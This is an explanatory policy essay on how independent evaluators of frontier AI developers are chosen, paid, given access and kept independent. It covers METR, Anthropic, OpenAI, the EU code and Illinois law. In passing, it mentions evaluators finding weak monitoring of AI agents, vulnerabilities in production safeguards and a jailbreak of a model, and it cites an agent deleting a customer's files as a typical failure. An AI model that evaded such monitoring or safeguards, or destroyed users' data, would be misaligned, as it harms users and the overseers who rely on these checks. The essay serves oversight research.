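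METR therefore seems free to criticise Anthropic, but it was much less free to publish evidence. Its statement on redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, describes the terms of the November assessment. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR used this right and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal for questions this important.

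Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could worsen the risks by helping other developers go faster. He also said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

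Both of his reasons are plausible, but information about what speeds up AI research is also information about how dangerous the speed-up could become. A company that removes it to protect trade secrets also protects itself from outside criticism, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

### How to weigh a redacted report

Redactions distort the evidence readers see, but they don't directly change a conclusion the evaluator based on all of it. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, seven pointing to rapid progress and three against it. If the developer redacts six, the remaining four could all point to rapid progress, or three of them could point against it. A reader who draws a conclusion from those four alone may do worse than one who relies on the evaluator's judgement.

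That judgement deserves more trust on some points than on others. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main estimates:

- **Speed of progress.** On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 that excluded the newest unreleased models. Outsiders can test the released models themselves, so they can check at least part of this claim.
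- **The contribution of AI.** METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain. Outsiders have much less evidence with which to check it.
- **Future obstacles.** METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have very little to go on except a judgement that METR itself considers shaky.

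Redacted evidence can also be less reassuring than the published evidence. In October, examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's August report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration. These are only two cases, both involving the same risk report, but they are a reason to be more cautious when a developer withholds a lot.

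METR also worked from data that Anthropic provided, so readers have to trust that nothing important was missing. Staff interviews make an omission easier to spot but can't rule one out. The best remedy would be to let a second evaluator, with different funders, read the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement. The public would get another opinion without Anthropic revealing its methods to competitors. A second opinion would be especially useful here because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

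### What embedded evaluators get

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's own offices, where they can use its internal systems, read its documents and question its staff. METR and Redwood Research carried out the first such engagements at frontier developers in 2026:

| Engagement | People and time | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, review of how it monitors its AI agents, published in March | One METR employee for three weeks | METR published a report with sensitive information redacted |
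| OpenAI, a similar review, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood for three weeks | The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site. They could publish only a broad summary |
| OpenAI, investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | METR and Redwood staff, six days on site | The team couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data |
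| Anthropic, embedded team announced on 15 October | Six METR employees | They have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |

The second of these engagements had the worst terms for readers. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact sensitive information from the public summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose those redactions, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or an important finding. The two evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

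Developers and evaluators were still arguing about these terms in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article, cited people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and one source said the company's position had softened by 8 October.

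A week later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

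These terms look stricter on Anthropic than those of the November assessment, which let it remove any non-public information. McCandlish said that assessment was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, so the heavy redactions in November don't show how the new terms work in practice. The first dispute over a redaction under the new terms will be better evidence of that.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still make redactions. METR is in the third tier, with employee-level access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

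SecureBio is in the first tier. If Anthropic can refuse permission to publish, the public might never see the report, even if SecureBio follows its own rules on wording and redaction.

Anthropic also says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. Testing a new relationship before sharing more secrets is reasonable, but SecureBio may have to please Anthropic to gain the freedom to criticise it. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier, and by basing the decision only on security and competence.

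### Accenture and the Forum's minimum conditions

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. The open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September sets five minimum conditions for this kind of arrangement:

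| The Forum's condition | Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty |
|---|---|
| The evaluator is meaningfully independent, has full editorial control and discloses conflicts. It has no other significant business with the developer | Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
| The developer uses several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio |
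| The evaluator is open about its methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board | Anthropic said in September that it was still working out the details of access and reporting |
| The evaluator has protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Accenture has other business connected with Anthropic that it could lose |
| The evaluator has access like that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic says its partnerships other than METR's have more limited access |

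The arrangement meets the condition on using several evaluators. Its biggest problem is Accenture's other business involving Anthropic. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a fairly small risk to a large contract can matter more than the evaluation fee. As a hypothetical example, if Accenture earned $2 million from testing Anthropic's models and $200 million from work connected with selling them, a 1% chance of losing the larger business would cost it $2 million on average, as much as it earned from testing. The companies could settle the question by publishing the real amounts, but NPR found that their press releases didn't address the conflict.

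Some arguments favour Accenture. It is so large that losing Anthropic's business would probably hurt it less than losing access to Claude would hurt a small nonprofit that exists to test frontier models. Faculty's staff could also be fairly well insulated from commercial pressure if their pay and promotion didn't depend on Accenture's sales of AI tools.

The Forum also has an interest in this condition. Staff from METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed its letter in a personal capacity, and their organisations might get more work if developers stopped using consultancies that also do other business with them. That doesn't make the condition wrong, since US limits on auditors' consulting work have a similar purpose.

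### Deeper access and growing too close

Inside access can change an evaluator's findings. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the company's published 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR and Redwood could ask OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation how it had compiled the records they were reading and then request a fuller set. An evaluator with only ordinary access to a finished model couldn't have done either.

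Staying longer also lets evaluators check whether a developer's repairs work. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but the two evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment for this reason, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, so that they would rely less on publishing a report as a last resort.

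The longer evaluators work beside a developer's staff, the more likely they are to become friends with them, adopt their assumptions or want to join them. The METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic shows that the risk is real. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. The paper considers similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, mainly to stop them taking secrets to a developer's competitors. A waiting period before joining the developer they assessed would do more to keep them independent. It would also make recruitment harder for organisations that already struggle to match developers' pay, so it may be best to apply it only to the people who lead an assessment.

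Some protections that developers want could make evaluators less independent. One proposal in the October talks was to ban evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then depend much more heavily on the company it chose. Applying the ban only to individual staff would protect most of the same secrets without this drawback.

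Another proposal was to have a developer's employees observe the evaluators at work. This could discourage staff from speaking candidly, especially at OpenAI after it dismissed METR's main technical contact. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with their staff.

Deeper access seems worth the risk that evaluators grow too close to the developer, because they can't judge much of what happens inside a developer from a few days with a finished model. A developer could reduce the risk by giving an organisation continuous access but changing the people on site every year or so. The evaluator could also ask colleagues who have never worked on site to read the evidence and draft their own conclusions before seeing the embedded team's.

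## Laws, accreditation and other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Anthropic offers its three tiers of access voluntarily and could withdraw them. A law can make a developer keep admitting outsiders even after a harsh report. The EU and Illinois have adopted such rules, and six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House. The EU rules, the Illinois rules and the White House promise all let the developer choose and pay its examiner.

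### Who must be examined

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice. Those that don't follow it must prove compliance another way, which may take more time and work.

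Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
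|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million the year before | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| What the outsider examines | The model | Whether the developer complies with the law's safety requirements | Whether the developer's controls and monitoring work |
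| Meaning of "independent" | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Neither party has a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result | Undefined |
| Status in early December 2026 | Published in July 2025, with a scoring system for evaluators still in development | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

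The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires outside evaluations in addition to the developer's own, with two exceptions in Appendix 3.5. One exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the code's conditions. The code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own earlier models to use them for this comparison. A model much more capable than its predecessors presumably wouldn't qualify, so this exception should matter mostly for minor releases.

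The other exception applies when a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. But the code also requires adequate access and time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, five times what SecureBio got with Astra. The EU's AI Office, which checks compliance, could therefore ask what terms the developer had offered.

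The code also forbids developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. This would help protect hidden test questions, though an evaluator can't easily check whether the developer complies.

Illinois requires an audit of the company rather than a test of its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the law doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer could pass its audit by following lax ones. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal problems that a few days of testing a finished model would not.

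The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's sales, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

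The audits may also never begin in their present form. They and the safety plans they check aren't due until 1 January 2028, a year after the law's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If Illinois designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter requirements, developers can comply with that instead. The White House Accord looks far too vague to qualify, but Congress could pass something stricter or override the state law. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

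### An accord without a definition of "independent"

The White House Accord commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out.

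At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. By the January date, they will also "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive its first report a year later.

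According to the National Law Review, the Accord does not specify auditors' qualifications, standards of independence or testing methods, and does not require publication of the results. A company could hire an auditor that also sells the company's products, keep the report private and announce that it had passed.

Some of the critics sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if the government required accreditation. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), says openly that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. These interests are a reason to be sceptical about the particular credentials audit firms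 recommend, but they don't weaken the main criticism, which anyone can check by reading a very short document.

Desai also gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later audits them, which gives it a reason not to find fault with its own work. A ban on shareholdings would not prevent this conflict.

OpenAI presents its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers plausible. The initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, while the Accord's controls also cover biosecurity and chemical threats. OpenAI may arrange further assessments of those threats, but the Accord doesn't specify how much an auditor must examine, so OpenAI could claim to have complied without them.

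### How far the EU and Illinois definitions reach

The Illinois rule on financial interests is stricter than AEF-1's requirement to disclose them. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire for the Illinois audit, though OpenAI could. Epoch AI couldn't audit a developer whose shares it owned.

But the law doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but a court might have to decide whether it covers Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools. The ban applies to the audit firm but doesn't explicitly cover its staff. The auditor's report must name the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have, so an employee who owned shares in the developer could apparently take part if the report disclosed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares.

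The EU definition covers more kinds of tie, but its reach depends on what counts as "dependence". A developer can presumably pay an evaluator's fee without making the evaluator dependent. Few people would object to a fee that made up 5% of the evaluator's income, but 60% would be hard to defend. The code gives no figure. It also doesn't specify whether an evaluator is operationally dependent on a developer if it can't do its research without that company's free tokens. METR, for example, perhaps couldn't do all of its work without such tokens.

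The AI Office is trying to make these terms more precise. In July 2026, it presented a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that the experts suggested changes to the draft, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The published views may still change. The AI Office had selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating such models, so some of them were probably commenting on the rules for scoring their own organisations. It needed their knowledge, but it would be sensible to also ask people who don't sell or conduct evaluations.

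### Who picks and who pays

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can reward a friendly one and drop one that displeases it. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that having someone else choose and pay the evaluator would remove much of the incentive to be lenient. Every alternative, however, gives some other party influence over the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other payment models, and its appendix covers them and the risks of having the audited company pay.

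In a **pooled industry fund**, developers pay into a common fund whose administrator pays the evaluators. An evaluator then has no direct customer to please. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer can still punish a harsh report by leaving. Suppose five developers contribute equally and ten evaluators share the money. If one developer leaves, all ten evaluators lose 20% of their income from the fund. An evaluator with five equal customers would lose the same 20% if one left. The fund therefore doesn't reduce the financial loss from a harsh report, and it gives the other nine evaluators a reason to resent the report. A multi-year commitment would help, since a developer couldn't withdraw its money in response to a single report.

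**A compulsory levy.** A law can require developers to pay into the fund, which stops them from leaving it. They could still lobby to reduce the levy or to put sympathetic people in charge of spending it. New York's experience shows that companies can influence this kind of law before it takes effect. If the levy is a percentage of developers' revenue, evaluators as a group will earn more when AI sells well and lose money if their findings slow the industry down. Basing the levy on the expected cost of testing would avoid this.

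A regulator or professional body could choose the evaluator even if the developer still paid. Britain's financial regulator already has a similar power to require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. An evaluator that hopes for more work would then need to impress the assigning body, which might have its own reasons to prefer an uncontroversial result. A developer would probably also ask for a right to reject evaluators on security grounds. If there are four qualified evaluators and one is lenient, random assignment gives the developer the lenient one 25% of the time. If the developer can reject two of the others, that rises to 50%, and if it can reject all three, it is certain to get the lenient one. The assigning body should therefore decide whether each objection is justified and publish how many objections each developer makes.

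*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* combines several of these ideas. It proposes a fund whose administrator would also appoint a panel to review disputed findings. The panel would have taken no part in the original evaluation, and a protected reserve within the fund would pay it. This seems better than letting a developer pay for a second opinion after a result it dislikes, but it would give the administrator a lot of power. Somebody would have to make sure that developers didn't choose the administrator.

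**An industry testing body.** *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. The discussions follow an essay in which Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Each company would have a reason to want strict tests of its rivals, which would put some pressure on the body to keep its standards high. But all of them would prefer tests they can pass, and they might not mind if the tests were too expensive for smaller competitors. A board with a majority of outsiders would reduce this risk.

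**Insurers.** An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want accurate tests, as Germany's boiler inspectors did. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments quickly settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and require frontier companies that sell to governments to carry explicit coverage. Two of the paper's listed authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit from both measures.

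An insurer has a financial interest in accurate tests only for losses up to the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million, and each year there is a 10% chance of a $5 million incident and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. The expected annual damage is $500,000 from the smaller incident and $10 million from the catastrophe, 20 times as much. But because of the limit, the insurer expects to pay only $100,000 a year for the catastrophe, so it has five times as much reason to fund tests that prevent the smaller incident. Insurance is therefore best suited to ordinary failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, and is a poor way to fund tests for the dangers that worry governments most. Developers can also shop for an insurer that asks few questions, although a careless insurer will eventually lose money on the smaller claims.

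### Government institutes

Publicly funded evaluators do not need fees from developers, but governments have their own interests. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are the obvious candidates for state-funded testing, though neither has much power over a developer that refuses to cooperate.

In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Officials said they had renegotiated arrangements from Joe Biden's presidency, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Such agreements depend on the company's consent, so a government institute that wants early access to the next model has some of the same reasons as METR or SecureBio to stay on good terms with the developer.

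Political priorities can also change quickly. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release. By the end of September, he was endorsing what he called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These policies can coexist, but a director whose budget depends on the administration might hesitate to publish a finding that makes self-policing look inadequate. Fixed terms and a legal duty to publish would give directors some protection.

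National rivalry adds another pressure. The government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, is supposed to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. An American institute would make that goal harder to reach if it found a serious danger in an American model, and easier if it found the same danger in a Chinese one. A Chinese institute would have the opposite incentives. A government that wanted a developer to build data centres in its country might also prefer a mild report. The best check is to run the same tests under the same conditions on domestic and foreign models, and to publish enough detail for an institute in another country to repeat them.

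None of this means that either institute has softened a report. UK AISI published the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5, even though the finding was unflattering to OpenAI. But a state-funded evaluator should disclose its government's commercial agreements with the developer, just as a nonprofit should disclose its grants.

As a legal alternative to voluntary access, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92(3) of the EU's AI Act. The criteria that the AI Office is drafting for evaluators hired by developers don't cover these experts, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Because the Commission would choose them, they wouldn't need a developer to invite them back, but they might worry about whether the Commission would, especially during a trade dispute with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

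### Licensed verification organisations

Someone also has to decide who is qualified to examine AI systems, and to remove those who do it badly. Several American states and members of Congress favour licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are expert bodies, usually private, that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A public authority licenses them and can withdraw the licence. *Key Institutional Considerations* lists the main laws and proposals as of October 2026:

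| Law or proposal | Status | Who approves the organisations | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | State Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five organisations | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced, December 2025 | State attorney general | No |
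| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | The draft outlines audits of frontier models every six months |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months for very large developers |

Supporters argue that private experts can update their methods faster than a government agency, and that a licence gives the public more assurance than a developer's own choice of examiner. In a survey by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the model, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of it. This is evidence that the idea is popular, but people can't tell from a short description whether it would work. In another survey, respondents rated IVOs combined with other kinds of oversight at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

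The main danger is that companies will shop for a lenient organisation. Suppose a state licenses five organisations, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw in a particular model. If the state assigns one at random, the model has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly approach all five and publish only a favourable result, the chance that at least one passes it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

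This assumes their mistakes are independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. The developer gains in the same way as a developer that enters many variants on Chatbot Arena and publishes the best score. Over several years, organisations that pass more models would get more customers, so the licensed market could become more lenient even if no organisation changed its standards.

Some of these laws would make a favourable verdict more valuable. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That encourages companies to volunteer for testing, but it also strengthens their incentive to look for an easy test. The federal discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would let a small organisation publish a critical report without fearing an expensive case, but it would also protect one that carelessly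 approved a dangerous model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Listing every engagement in a public register before the work starts would also help, because readers could see when a developer hired three examiners and published only one report. Illinois doesn't require such a register. A developer there must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the audit section of the law doesn't cover what happens if the developer dismisses the auditor before the report is finished.

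### Who checks the examiner

Illinois has no licensing body for auditors. Auditors must have demonstrated competence and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though such standards barely exist for frontier AI. The legislator behind the bill expected small specialist firms and large accounting firms to do the work. The legislature clarified the auditors' qualifications partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic will be among the companies audited, though its advice may have been good.

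The state will also find it hard to check an audit afterwards. The law gives the attorney general and the state's emergency agency access to the auditor's report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security information from their copy. The developer must explain the redactions where it can, and keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that the body overseeing evaluators receive the full report, including confidential material. That seems necessary, because an overseer that sees only what the public sees can't tell whether the auditor ignored something.

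The paper also recommends that an independent authority settle disputes over access and that evaluators be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a developer could withhold the most worrying records and receive a clean report because the evaluator found nothing wrong in the rest. Its four authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or advise on it, so they may benefit from a larger market for evaluations, but this recommendation would mostly make evaluations harder to sell.

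*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The nonprofit could discipline auditors by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The paper also proposes several levels of certification, with endorsements for particular specialities, so an evaluator that is excellent at biology would not automatically qualify to judge a company's cybersecurity.

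The new body would raise the same questions about independence as the evaluators it oversees unless it had secure funding and some staff from outside the field. Many of the paper's authors work for those evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The people who know enough to run the body may be former colleagues of both the evaluators and the developers. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that this shared background can produce a "monoculture" in which everyone looks for the same risks. An overseer could bring in forensic scientists or financial auditors, who know how examiners go wrong even if they know less about AI.

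*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Without them, someone who has just left OpenAI might be asked to judge a safety system she helped build.

Accreditation also requires a way to measure how well evaluators perform. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. An overseer could ask a developer to plant ten known flaws in a model and see how many each evaluator finds. An evaluator that found nine would deserve more trust than one that found three, whatever their credentials. But this would test skill more than honesty, because an evaluator that knows it is being tested has a strong incentive to report what it finds. To detect leniency, the overseer would need to have some of the flaws planted in models that evaluators examine in their regular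 work, without telling them which models.
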